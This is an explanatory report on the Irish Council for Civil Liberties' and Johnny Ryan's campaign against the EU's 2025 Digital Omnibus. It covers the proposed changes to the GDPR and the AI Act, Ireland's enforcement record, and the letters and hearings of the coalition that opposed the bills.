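# The Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Johnny Ryan's campaign against the EU Digital Omnibus

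## What would the Digital Omnibus change, and who are ICCL and Johnny Ryan?

The Digital Omnibus is a package of two bills that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed on 19 November 2025. The data omnibus amends the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main personal data law since 2018, along with the ePrivacy rules on cookies and several other data laws. The AI omnibus amends the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The Commission presented both bills as simplification. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation in Dublin, opposed them as a rollback that would entrench large US technology firms. The AI omnibus became law in July 2026, while the data omnibus was still under negotiation in early December 2026.

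### ICCL and its Enforce unit

The future Irish president Mary Robinson, the lawyer Kader Asmal and others founded ICCL in 1976. Its Enforce unit works on data and AI law, and its reach goes well beyond Ireland because Google, Meta and many other technology firms have their EU headquarters there. Under the GDPR, the regulator in a company's home country takes the lead in supervising it, which for these firms is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

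Johnny Ryan directs Enforce. In 2018, while working for Brave, which makes a privacy-focused web browser, he complained to the DPC about real-time bidding, the system that fills much of the advertising space on the web. Software auctions the space while a page loads, sending details about the reader to the many companies that might bid. Ryan argued that nobody controls what those companies do with the details. In 2022 Belgium's regulator, ruling on complaints from Ryan and others, found that the advertising industry's standard system for consent pop-ups broke the GDPR. That same year, Ryan took the DPC to court for failing to act on his 2018 complaint. This experience led to ICCL's position on the omnibus, which is that Europe should enforce its existing law before rewriting it. Kris Shrishak, a computer scientist and senior fellow at Enforce, works on AI.

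### How the EU makes a law, and why this one came as an omnibus

The Commission drafts an EU bill, which must then be agreed by the elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 governments. Parliament's committees amend the bill, and the full chamber approves a negotiating position. The Council settles its own position under the member state holding its six-month presidency. Negotiators from Parliament and the Council then meet the Commission in a "trilogue" to work out a common text, and both bodies vote on the result. The data omnibus went to Parliament's industry and civil liberties committees, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. At the launch, IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, reported that the AI omnibus proceeded separately so that it could move faster, because the AI Act's rules for high-risk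 systems were due to start in August 2026.

An omnibus is a single bill that amends several laws at once. The data omnibus would amend nine laws and repeal four more. In *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for Parliament's internal market committee, Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026) acknowledge that the method can make laws more consistent. They also report that legal scholars worry it narrows consultation and, by combining so many changes, makes it harder for lawmakers to check whether each one is proportionate.

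The Commission says the Digital Omnibus is meant to improve competitiveness. It relies on the 2024 report by Mario Draghi, former president of the European Central Bank, which attributed part of Europe's economic weakness to the accumulation of rules. The Commission has promised to cut administrative burdens by 25 per cent for companies generally and by 35 per cent for small and medium-sized ones. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the text of the data omnibus, estimates savings of at least €1 billion a year and another €1 billion in one-off costs, for a total of €5 billion or more over three years. The two rounded figures add up to €4 billion over that period; the Commission leaves the breakdown to a separate staff document.

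The estimate for the AI omnibus is up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of that comes from ending companies' duty to train their staff in AI, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service.

The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment for either bill, saying the amendments were technical. That description fits some of the data omnibus, such as a single online portal for reporting cyber incidents, but it fits the amendments to the GDPR much less well. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė call these the most far-reaching part of the package. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for data protection, said at the launch that the amendments to the GDPR did not amount to reopening it.

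### The main changes

The table compares the law as of November 2025 with the Commission's proposals. Parliament and the governments have since worked on both texts.

| Subject | Law before | Commission proposal |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: what counts as personal data | Any information about a person whom someone can identify, directly or indirectly | The same, except that information is not personal for a holder with no realistic means of identifying the person |
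| GDPR: legal ground for training AI | Companies may rely on legitimate interest case by case, under the general rule | A new Article 88c names AI development and operation as possible legitimate interests and adds safeguards |
| GDPR: sensitive data left over in training sets | A company may not use it unless one of ten exceptions applies, such as explicit consent | A new exception for AI, if the company tries to avoid such data and removes or shields what it finds |
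| AI Act: start of high-risk duties | 2 August 2026 for listed uses, 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products | Once standards are ready, and at the latest 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act: registration | A provider that judges its system exempt from the high-risk rules must still enter it in an EU database | No entry for exempt systems |
| AI Act: literacy | Companies must make sure that their staff understand AI | The Commission and member states promote AI literacy instead |
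| AI Act: documentation | Small and medium-sized firms may file simplified technical documents | Somewhat larger firms, the "small mid-caps", may do so too |

The change to the definition of personal data matters most for pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Regulators have tended to take what Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė call the absolute view: if anyone could trace the data to a person, every holder must treat it as personal. On the relative view, whether data is personal depends on who holds it. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had passed coded comments from shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte. The agency could match the codes to people, but Deloitte had no key. The Court accepted that such data may be personal for the sender but not for the recipient.

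The Commission says that it is only writing this case law into the GDPR. IAPP's *EU Digital Omnibus* agrees and complains that regulators have ignored the Court for years. But the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which national regulators coordinate, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers in a joint opinion to reject the definition (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They said it departs from the case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. A holder for whom the data is not personal falls, in principle, outside the GDPR altogether. Under a new Article 41a, the Commission could also set technical criteria for when pseudonymised data stops being personal for certain holders. The EDPB would have eight weeks to give an opinion on a draft.

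The Digital Omnibus would also make several smaller changes to the GDPR. A company could refuse a person's request to see their data, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. Companies would have 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach to the regulator, and would have to report only breaches likely to put people at high risk. Websites would have to let people refuse cookies with one click, then wait six months before asking again.

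### The legitimate interest test, and a chatbot trained on old posts

A company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. The best known is consent. Another, legitimate interest, lets a company use data without consent if it passes a three-step test. First, it must have a legitimate interest, its own or someone else's. Second, it must need the data to achieve that interest. Third, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest. The third step is harder to pass when the data is sensitive or about children, when the company uses data on a large scale, or when people would not reasonably expect the use.

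Suppose a social network wants to train a chatbot on ten years of its users' posts. Most of the posts are about holidays and football, but some reveal that the writer or a relative is ill.

The existing GDPR may already let the company use the ordinary posts on the basis of legitimate interest. A commercial aim can qualify, so building a chatbot probably does. The company must then show that it needs these posts, and its claim fails if licensed text, or a smaller set without names, would produce as good a chatbot. The next step, balancing the company's interest against those of its users, is harder to pass. Users wrote the posts for friends, in some cases as children, years before the company thought of a chatbot. The ztfr.eu blog post *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that people generally do not expect their data to train models, and this counts against the company. Safeguards such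 as early notice, an easy way to object and filters that remove names can help its case. The company must also respect purpose limitation, the GDPR principle that data collected for one purpose may not later be used for an incompatible one.

Legitimate interest is not enough for posts about illness, because health data belongs to the special categories, along with data on political opinions, religion or sexuality. The company would need the writer's explicit consent, or would have to show that the writer had plainly made the information public. A post to friends does not make it public in this sense, and a user cannot make that choice for a sick relative. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that one sensitive item can bring a whole batch of data under the ban on using special category data if the company collects it all together and cannot separate the items. Read literally,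 the ruling means the network must either filter out every sensitive item or not train on the posts at all, and the Commission wanted to remove this difficulty.

Under the proposal, the company would have little trouble with the interest step, because Article 88c names AI development as a legitimate interest, but it would still have to pass the necessity and balancing steps. The regulators therefore doubted that the article was needed. *Digital Omnibus*, the EDPB's summary of the joint opinion, notes that the EDPB had already accepted in 2024 that legitimate interest could cover AI in some cases. The bill's recitals tilt the balancing step slightly in the company's favour, since it could cite benefits to society at large, as any chatbot maker could.

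In return, Article 88c would give users an unconditional right to object, whereas a company can now refuse an objection if it has compelling grounds. Objecting would be more useful before training, because there is no obvious way to remove one person's posts from a model afterwards. The article also seems to have been drafted in haste. The published text would require companies to protect people against the "non-disclosure" of data left in a model, when the Commission must have meant disclosure.

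The treatment of the illness posts would change more. The company would no longer need consent for posts it collected unintentionally, but it would have to show that it took measures to keep them out and removed the ones it found. If removing them would take disproportionate effort, for instance because it meant re-engineering the model, the company would instead have to stop the chatbot from using or revealing them. William Fry, an Irish law firm, says this alternative to removal appears to be an exception to people's right to have their data erased. A company that wanted the illness posts to build a medical chatbot could not use the new exception. But that limit is in the recitals, which guide judges without binding them. The proposed exception itself covers processing "in the context of the development and operation of an AI system", subject to the duties above.

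Other parts of the bill could also help the network. The proposed definition of scientific research would include technological development with a commercial aim, if it also contributes to knowledge and follows ethical standards. If the training qualified, the network could skip checking whether the training was compatible with the original purpose of the posts. The new definition of personal data would do little for the network itself, which knows who its users are. But the posts might not count as personal data for an outside laboratory that received them in coded form, as long as it could not realistically trace the writers, for example by searching for their words online.

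### The changes to the AI Act

High-risk systems are those in uses that the AI Act regulates strictly, such as software that analyses CVs, evaluates school exams or assesses loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Their makers were supposed to use technical standards to help them meet the new duties, but the standards were late. The Commission therefore proposed that the duties start six months after it confirmed that standards or other support were ready, or twelve months after for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In either case, the duties would start no later than the final dates in the table. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė note that companies would find it hard to plan unless the timing of the Commission's confirmation was predictable.

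A delay of this kind can exempt some systems altogether. Those already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if their design later changes significantly. The Commission kept this rule and tied it to the new dates, as Inside Privacy's *Digital Omnibus Package Series* explains. A recruitment tool launched in mid-2027 and never significantly redesigned could therefore have stayed outside the high-risk rules permanently, whereas under the original timetable it would have had to comply from the start.

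The registration change affects providers who judge that their own system, though used in a sensitive field, is not high-risk because it does only a narrow or procedural task. The public database would have shown who had made that judgement. Without registration, the company need not disclose its decision unless an authority asks. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body that supported most of the AI omnibus, objected to this change, Niestadt reports. The Commission also proposed to let companies use special category data, under safeguards, to detect and correct bias in any AI system. Under another proposal, generative AI systems already on the market would get six more months to start marking their output as artificial.

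### The leaked draft

Some criticism of the omnibus predates its publication. PYMNTS's *European Commission to Propose New Limitations to GDPR Rules* (2025) reports that an internal draft was circulating by 10 November 2025 and already contained the new definition of personal data and the use of legitimate interest for AI. *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* (2025), a summary of the leaks by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, adds that the Commission had not yet decided whether to delay the AI Act.

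The draft would also have limited special category data to data that "directly" revealed a sensitive fact about someone, but the Commission dropped that clause before 19 November. Existing case law also covers data from which such a fact can be inferred. In its 2024 *Lindenapotheke* judgment, the Court of Justice treated customers' orders from an online pharmacy as health data. In the chatbot example, the clause would have kept special protection for a post that read "I have diabetes" but removed it from one asking which shops sell glucose strips at night. The published bill leaves both posts protected, subject to the new exception for AI training. ICCL signed its first joint letter against the omnibus on 11 November, with the privacy group noyb and the network European Digital Rights, when people outside the Commission had seen only the leaked draft.

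## What do ICCL and Ryan object to, and how strong are their arguments?

In their joint letter, ICCL, noyb and European Digital Rights (EDRi) objected to what the leaked draft would do to the GDPR and the AI Act, and to the Commission's haste. Ryan took the argument further in *The EU has let US tech giants run riot*, a Guardian article of 12 November 2025 written with Georg Riekeles of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. Riekeles and Ryan (2025) argued that Europe's problem is a failure to enforce its rules rather than too many rules, and that diluting the GDPR would make Europe a "digital vassal" of the United States.

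Both texts responded to the leak, and some of what they attacked was not in the published bill. Riekeles and Ryan warned that weaker protection for special category data would leave children more exposed to feeds that push self-harm and suicide, because the algorithms of TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube rely on such data. But the Commission dropped the "directly" clause, and the remaining exception covers only data that AI developers collect unintentionally. A feed that steers an unhappy teenager towards particular videos uses the data on purpose, so the warning has much less force against the published text. In its analysis of 1 December, noyb acknowledged that the Commission had removed some heavily criticised changes, but accused it of slipping in others.

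Riekeles and Ryan's complaint about procedure was half right. They said the Commission was using an inappropriate manoeuvre to skip impact assessments and avoid scrutiny in Parliament. The EDPB and EDPS also regretted the lack of a full impact assessment, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2026). The law firm King & Spalding adds that the Commission's own departments had about five working days to review the draft, and that until days before publication the Commission had apparently intended to evaluate the GDPR thoroughly in 2026 before changing it. But Parliament kept its full powers over both bills, and a year later it had still not settled its position on the data omnibus.

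### AI training

Riekeles and Ryan wrote that the new rule on legitimate interest would let Google, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft "legitimise years of ill-gotten data gains" and put them beyond the reach of European competitors. The joint letter criticised the privilege the draft gave AI firms.

Much of what ICCL and Ryan feared was already possible. In Opinion 28/2024, requested by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), the EDPB accepted that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for AI. The opinion also covered models that a company had trained unlawfully. Regulators can fine the company, or order it to delete the training data or even the model. The unlawful training may also make later use of the model unlawful if it still contains personal data, but the GDPR does not apply to later use of a truly anonymous model. In May 2025 an appeal court in Cologne, citing legitimate interest,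 refused to stop Meta from training AI on its adult users' public posts. The *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes continuing supervision of such training by the large firms based in Ireland.

Against this background, Article 88c looks like a modest change. Companies would still have to justify their training data, contrary to what the Guardian article suggested. They would have to pass the legitimate interest test and, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, keep the data to a minimum. Article 88c also has no provision making training that broke the law in 2023 lawful retroactively. It would affect past gains more indirectly, because it covers the operation of AI as well as its development. A company could cite it to justify continuing to run an old model, and a regulator might become more reluctant to order that model's deletion.

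PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections* quotes the regulators' view, from their joint opinion, that the Commission's proposed article is unnecessary. That view weakens the Commission's case for the article, but it also weakens the idea that the article would transform the law. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, counts the added certainty as a gain. It has a point, since an EDPB opinion does not bind the courts and a company planning a large investment would rather rely on a statute.

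The charge that AI gets privileged treatment is stronger for special category data. The GDPR mostly applies in the same way whatever technology a company uses, but the new exception is only for AI. A company that built an ordinary searchable database from old posts could not use the exception, even if it had collected remarks about illness as unintentionally as an AI developer. But the regulators were closer to the Commission than to ICCL on this point. The EDPB and EDPS welcomed the aim of the exception and asked for a clearer scope and for safeguards throughout the life of the system.

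The regulators agreed with the campaign most closely on the definition of personal data. They rejected the new wording and said the Commission should not decide when pseudonymised data stops being personal. Addleshaw Goddard notes their concern that the definition could encourage companies to look for loopholes. Riekeles and Ryan had claimed that much of the plan contradicted the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the rulings of its top court. On this one change, the regulators agreed that the Commission had gone beyond the case law.

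### Would enforcement break up the giants?

Ryan's main argument concerns market power. People give Meta information to use a social network, and Meta then uses that information elsewhere in its business, for instance to target advertising. Riekeles and Ryan cite US court documents that show what they call a "free-for-all" of data inside the company. A new competitor in advertising has no such information, so it cannot target its advertisements as well or charge as much for them. Meta can then carry its data and profits into the next market and repeat the process, which leads to "cascading monopolies".

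Purpose limitation is supposed to interrupt this when Meta reuses the data. If the new use is incompatible with the original one, Meta needs the user's consent or a specific law that allows it. Riekeles and Ryan conclude that enforcing this one principle "would effectively break up every giant US tech firm".

Germany has tried something similar. In 2019 its competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Facebook from combining users' data with data from WhatsApp, Instagram and outside websites without their consent. The authority's president called this an internal divestiture of Facebook's data. The Court of Justice largely supported the authority in 2023, and the authority closed the case in 2024 after Meta had given users more control over the combination of their data. The EU's Digital Markets Act has also required the largest platforms to obtain consent for combining data across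 services since March 2024, but Meta is still one company and still dominates social media.

Ryan could reply that both rules rely too much on consent, which a company with billions of users is well placed to get, but the GDPR also allows reuse with consent. Even if regulators kept Meta's databases apart, its users would stay because their friends are there. Strict enforcement could weaken the link between one market and the next, but "break up" overstates its likely effect.

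The GDPR may even have helped the largest firms, as the think tank Bruegel has argued. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside firms that supplied them with advertising, analytics and other technology. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15 per cent. They were more likely to drop smaller suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent, which mainly benefited Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising.

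This is awkward for anyone who presents the GDPR as a way to curb large technology firms. Ryan's theory is that the law discouraged companies from sharing data with one another while regulators paid little attention to how data moved inside Google and Facebook. If he is right, enforcing purpose limitation inside those companies would correct the imbalance. The study is compatible with his explanation but does not test it, because no regulator has yet enforced the principle there as fully as Ryan wants.

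Europe's weakness in technology also has causes that neither the GDPR nor its enforcement can remove. The Asset's *Europe's tech deregulation destined to backfire* cites work by the legal scholar Anu Bradford and others on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, differences between national rules and the difficulty of attracting foreign talent. The article also supports part of Ryan's case, adding that weak enforcement, especially of competition law, let large firms crush or buy promising European start-ups. Riekeles and Ryan point to China, where DeepSeek built competitive AI under what they describe as much stricter rules. This shows that strict rules and successful AI can coexist, but the Chinese rules they mention apply before a model's public release, and the example is weak evidence of how much the GDPR burdens a European start-up.

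### Ireland's record

Riekeles and Ryan call Ireland's enforcement record "dismal". The DPC replies that it has imposed more than €4 billion in fines. In February 2026 one of its commissioners, Des Hogan, told an Irish parliamentary committee that large platforms were challenging all but two of the decisions against them, according to the Irish Examiner's *Commission facing Big Tech's 'very well-resourced legal teams' in data protection cases*. He expected the courts to overturn some but thought most were defensible.

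Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* reports that the DPC completed four large inquiries in 2025 and imposed fines of about €530.8 million, but €530 million of that came from a single decision on TikTok's transfers of data to China. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* reports that the Irish High Court upheld the findings against TikTok in June 2026 but left the amount of the fines for a later judgment.

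Ryan also complained that the DPC had not completed a single EU inquiry into Google. The DPC completed one on 21 September 2026, when it fined the company €403 million for its handling of location data. Duball reports in *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry* that the inquiry opened in early 2020 and concerned conduct between May 2018 and February 2020. The DPC gave Google six months to comply with the law, while Google said the case was about old policies that it had since changed. An inquiry into the dating app Tinder took even longer. It opened in January 2020, and the DPC fined Tinder's operator €11 million in November 2026 (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

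Ryan's own case shows the delay best. The DPC opened an inquiry into Google's advertising auctions in 2019, the year after his complaint. He went to court because he thought the inquiry left out the issues he had raised, but his challenge failed, according to Echo Live's *Court dismisses academic's challenge against DPC over investigation into Google complaint*. Newman (2025) reported in *Irish Google adtech probe draft conclusion due in early 2026, official says* that in November 2025, more than seven years after the complaint, a DPC commissioner still expected only preliminary conclusions in early 2026.

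The claim that Ireland does not act against Google is out of date, but the record supports the complaint that it acts slowly. A fine six years later, for practices Google says it has abandoned, does little for a competitor that needed the market to change in 2020.

Riekeles and Ryan say that the other regulators could use a vote at the EDPB to force Ireland to act. This has worked before. In December 2022 the EDPB overruled the DPC's draft decisions on Facebook and Instagram, which had accepted that Meta could base personalised advertising on its contract with users. In 2023, at Norway's request, it ordered the DPC to extend a ban on personalised advertising without users' consent to the whole European Economic Area. Meta responded by asking users to accept personalised advertising or pay a subscription. An EDPB vote can therefore change the legal basis of a business, though Meta's business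 remained largely intact. The procedure works best when there is already a draft decision or an urgent case, and is less suited to starting an investigation that the DPC does not want.

The two authors make the same argument about cookie banners, which they say would become largely obsolete if regulators applied the GDPR properly to online advertising. The Belgian ruling of 2022 was a victory for this kind of enforcement, but the banners remain. The EDPB and EDPS strongly support new rules to reduce them, including automatic browser signals. RTÉ reports that EDRi saw value in such a signal but complained that it would apply only after two years and would not cover many media sites.

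### Who would gain?

The campaign says the omnibus serves large US technology firms. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, compared the Commission's proposals with what those firms and their associations had requested, and found many similarities. The similarities do not prove influence, which would require evidence that the Commission changed its mind because of the lobbying. The proposal on legitimate interest follows a view the regulators had already taken in 2024, and the new definition of personal data starts from a court judgment, though it goes further.

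The Commission argues that smaller companies have the most to gain because they have fewer lawyers to handle the same rules. The International Center for Law and Economics, a US research group, also supports the reform. Critics often discount such support because of who pays for it. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that studies multinationals, argues that technology companies fund policy organisations because the analysis will largely favour them. One US think tank answered that it had also criticised large technology companies. Funding is a good reason to check an argument, but it cannot show that the argument is wrong.

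The likely gains differ by provision. A clearer right to train AI on personal data is worth most to companies that already hold a lot of it. A social network has years of posts, while a start-up must buy or scrape its data and has fewer ways to tell people they can object. On this point, the campaign's prediction is plausible. The new definition of personal data would help companies that receive coded data from others, including small laboratories as well as advertising firms. The simpler paperwork for "small mid-caps" would not help Google or Meta.

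### The AI Act

ICCL's case on the AI Act is less developed than its case on the GDPR. The Guardian article barely discusses the Act, and the joint letter objects mainly to delayed penalties, weaker transparency and exemptions based on company size.

The leaked draft would have postponed fines for breaking the transparency rules until August 2027. The published bill replaced this with the six-month grace period for marking AI output, so the objection only partly applies. On company size, the bill made concessions to "small mid-caps" but did not exempt them from the high-risk rules. ICCL could fairly object that a recruitment tool does not become less risky because its maker has 500 employees.

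The longer delay, for high-risk systems, had a practical reason. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the AI omnibus, has no obvious sympathy for large technology firms. Yet his *Ireland's digital moment* (2026) describes the proposal as a response to a "stark, practical crisis" over technical standards. *AI omnibus* (2026), by DIGITALEUROPE, the industry's main European association, adds that official guidance was still pending and several countries were still setting up their enforcement authorities. Companies had also lobbied intensely for a delay, as Slaughter and May's *AI Act changes* notes, but the standards would have been late anyway.

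Ryan's call to enforce existing law is less persuasive for the AI Act. The GDPR had applied for seven years when the Commission proposed to amend it, but the AI Act's high-risk rules had not yet taken effect, so there was no enforcement to improve. A better objection is that the delay would permanently exempt some systems already on the market. Soares (2026) emphasised this danger in April in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. The Commission could have postponed the rules and still required those systems to comply later.

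The shortage of standards does not explain the other changes either, because a company needs no technical standard to train its staff or enter its name in a database. The EDPB and EDPS wanted to keep both duties, according to Mondaq's *EDPB, EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on Simplifying AI Rule Implementation*.

### "AI hype" and the bubble

ICCL also questioned the Commission's reasons for wanting to help the AI industry. In a budget speech in May 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said AI had been expected to approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year". ICCL asked the Commission for its evidence. After a long process, the Commission disclosed that von der Leyen had relied on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI (Combs, 2025, *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on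 superintelligence*).

On 10 November ICCL published an open letter in which 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to retract the statement, assess such marketing claims carefully and seek impartial scientific advice. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims* reports that they argued no data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. A week later the letter had more than 200 signatories. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, the Commission replied that it was not predicting human-level AI for 2026, only saying that AI was progressing faster than older forecasts had suggested.

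The scientists were right about the sources. All three executives had a financial interest in high expectations, and the Commission could have consulted independent researchers. But von der Leyen's forecast was much better than the scientists thought. She had said that AI would approach human reasoning, and by the end of 2026 it plainly had. During that year AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November. Their performance at ordinary work was more uneven. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had matched or surpassed human professionals on 41 per cent of a set of real freelance projects, up from 2.5 per cent for the best system a year earlier.

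Kris Shrishak of ICCL, one of the signatories, also made an argument about electricity use that does not depend on the forecast. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) objected to the Commission's "AI first" policy, under which organisations should consider AI whenever they make strategic decisions. They also pointed out that the EU wanted to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years, although data centres already used 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2024. More capable AI may justify some of that use, but it would not make the electricity easier to supply.

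Riekeles and Ryan added that Europe should be careful about changing its laws for what might be a "dangerous speculative bubble". They estimated that large language models had generated $0.24 trillion in the previous year and had cost $1.5 trillion to develop and run. The cost estimate is probably too high, because it equals a 2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner for all spending on AI, which included smartphones and personal computers.

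The point about losses has held up better. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. That month the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to financial risks and that share prices depended on the industry delivering the profits investors expected. It remains uncertain whether this is a bubble. Even if it is, falling share prices would not settle whether companies should be able to train AI on people's old posts, and that question becomes more important as the models become more capable.

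## How was the campaign run, and who joined it?

ICCL campaigned mainly through joint letters, while Ryan wrote articles and gave evidence to the Irish parliament. Until 19 November 2025, the campaign aimed to stop the Commission from proposing the amendments. After that, ICCL and its allies also focused on Ireland's data protection commissioners, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators and, from July 2026, the Irish ministers chairing the Council.

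### The letters of November 2025

ICCL, EDRi and noyb sent their letter of 11 November to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, and Michael McGrath. They asked the Commission to keep deregulatory amendments out of the omnibus and to leave any substantive reform to its Digital Fitness Check, a broader review of how the EU's digital laws work together. According to noyb's *Digital omnibus brings deregulation, not simplification* (2025), the three groups did not object to making those laws more consistent. They complained that the amendments broke assurances the Commission had given in a dialogue on the GDPR earlier that year, and that the Commission had not mentioned these amendments in its call for evidence on the omnibus. An organisation answering that call would have had little reason to send evidence about the definition of personal data.

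A much larger coalition followed with its own letter, Amnesty International's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights*. It had 127 signatories, including ICCL, and EDRi's later copy (2025) lists 133. Agence Europe's *127 organisations denounce "biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history"* dates the letter to 11 November, but noyb and the European Civic Forum (2025), which signed it, give 13 November. Agence Europe may have confused this letter with the smaller one.

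The coalition asked the Commission to "immediately halt" any attempt to reopen the GDPR, the ePrivacy rules or the AI Act. This went further than the first letter, which allowed for reform after a proper review. ICCL signed both letters, although they differ on whether the GDPR should change at all.

The coalition's main strength was its breadth. Its members included trade unions, disability and anti-racism networks, environmental groups and an Austrian farmers' association, few of which would normally take a position on pseudonymised data. The letter gave each of them a reason to care by mentioning the energy and water that AI consumes, automated decisions about who receives benefits, and an investigation in which commercially traded location data revealed EU officials' home addresses. The coalition also exaggerated in places, warning that AI providers could secretly exempt themselves from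 all obligations when the Commission wanted only to end the public registration of exempt systems.

The Commission published the bills six days later, without the "directly" clause on special category data. The letters may have contributed to the change, but the Commission's own departments were also reviewing the draft at the time.

### Allies with different priorities

On publication day, opponents of the package stressed different reasons for opposing it. ICCL warned that legitimate interest as a basis for training AI was open to "misuse by Chinese and US companies", according to Agence Europe's *'omnibus' simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework*. Amnesty International cited illegal surveillance and discriminatory profiling. EDRi's *Commission's Digital Omnibus is a major rollback of EU digital protections* urged Parliament and the governments to reject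 the package, and said industry had privileged access while the Commission wrote it.

The European consumer organisation BEUC came closest to Ryan's economic argument. In a letter to Virkkunen and McGrath on 12 November, BEUC (2025) predicted that the main winners would be data brokers from outside the EU and AI developers in the United States and China, and that consumers would give up their data as well as their money for services. It also gave the AI Act more attention than ICCL did, objecting to the end of the duty to train staff and to the concessions for small mid-caps.

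Trade unions were concerned with the workplace, where employers use AI to hire and monitor people. Several had signed the coalition's letter, and on 28 November the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) called on the Commission to withdraw the whole package. ETUC's *Commission must respect EU rule-making rather than bowing to Silicon Valley* (2025) cited the EU Ombudsman's finding of maladministration from the day before. That finding supported the unions' complaint about the Commission's method, although it concerned how the Commission had prepared earlier bills, not the Digital Omnibus. The unions also asked for public investment and new competition policies, whereas Ryan puts enforcement of the GDPR first.

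The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC), a state body, joined the criticism in December. Its *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025), a letter to the Department of Enterprise, opposed a broad dismantling of digital protections. IHREC had a direct stake in the AI omnibus because it is one of nine Irish bodies that the AI Act entitles to information about high-risk systems.

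On the other side, CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies including Google and Amazon, wanted a more ambitious reform. The centre-right EPP, the largest group in Parliament, hoped to adopt the package quickly. EU governments were divided. Slovenia, Estonia and Austria had said the GDPR needed no further amendment at that time, while Germany favoured changing it and, according to Agence Europe, was winning France over.

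Allies ran parts of the campaign in 2026 without ICCL. In February the Finnish politician Aura Salla became rapporteur on the data omnibus for Parliament's industry committee, leading its work on the bill. She had headed Meta's EU lobbying from 2020 to 2023. Seven watchdog groups asked the committee to withdraw her appointment, as Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026) reported in *Call to withdraw European Parliament's Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*. They said that Salla had lobbied Parliament on the same privacy rules and had not listed the job as a potential conflict of interest. ICCL did not sign the request, though it soon made a similar argument about officials in Dublin.

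ICCL was also not among the 40 organisations behind Amnesty International's *Safeguard the AI Act*, a letter sent shortly before the trilogue on the AI omnibus. These groups still wanted lawmakers to reject the bill, but also made detailed requests, such as that the public register show why a provider considered its system exempt. They objected to weaker rules for medical AI and to limits on the information that bodies like IHREC could demand from companies.

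ICCL did sign a letter closer to its own priorities, the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Letter to EU Institutions* (2026), dated 27 February. In it, 29 organisations asked the EU to enforce its existing laws instead of loosening them. They also proposed that governments use their purchasing power to support alternatives to the largest technology firms, and that people be able to switch services easily. The campaign had mostly lacked such proposals in November. The signatories also wanted one new law, a strong Digital Fairness Act against deceptive and addictive design.

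### The Irish parliament's hearing

The justice committee of the Irish parliament discussed the Digital Omnibus on 24 March 2026. Ryan used part of his evidence to criticise how Ireland chooses its data protection commissioners. In posts the next day as @johnnyryan (2026), he said that new documents showed serious problems in the recruitment process. He wrote that the Department of Justice's criteria favoured general management skills and kept any "serious, credible enforcer" off the shortlist. The interviews set aside ten minutes for expertise, and a corporate lawyer who works for large technology firms led that part.

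This moved the hearing away from the text of the bills, but it was central to Ryan's case that Europe should enforce the GDPR before rewriting it. On that view, who enforces it in Ireland matters as much as any amendment.

Tetyana Lokot and Eileen Culloty, media researchers at Dublin City University, focused more closely on the package. In their *Opening Statement on the Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), they said that smaller companies needed clarity and consistent enforcement, but that the bills would make things more complex for them. They also criticised the lack of an impact assessment and warned that the Irish bodies that could promote AI literacy had little funding for it.

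### The demand that Ireland step aside

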